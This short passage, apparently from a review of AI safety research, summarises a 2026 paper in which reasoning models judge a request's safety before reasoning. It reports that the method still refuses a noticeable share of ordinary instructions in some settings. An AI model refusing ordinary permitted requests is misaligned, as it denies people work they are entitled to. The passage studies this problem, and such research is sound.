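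Some over-refusal remains even with methods designed to avoid it. *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models by Promoting Safety Decision-Making before Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026) has the model decide whether a request is safe before it starts reasoning. In tests on 500 ordinary instructions and a set of harmful prompts, this method balanced unnecessary refusals against harmful answers better than the methods it was compared with, but in some settings it still refused a noticeable share of the ordinary instructions. Disputes over which prompts are harmless can't explain many of these refusals, because the instructions did not come from a benchmark of alarming prompts.
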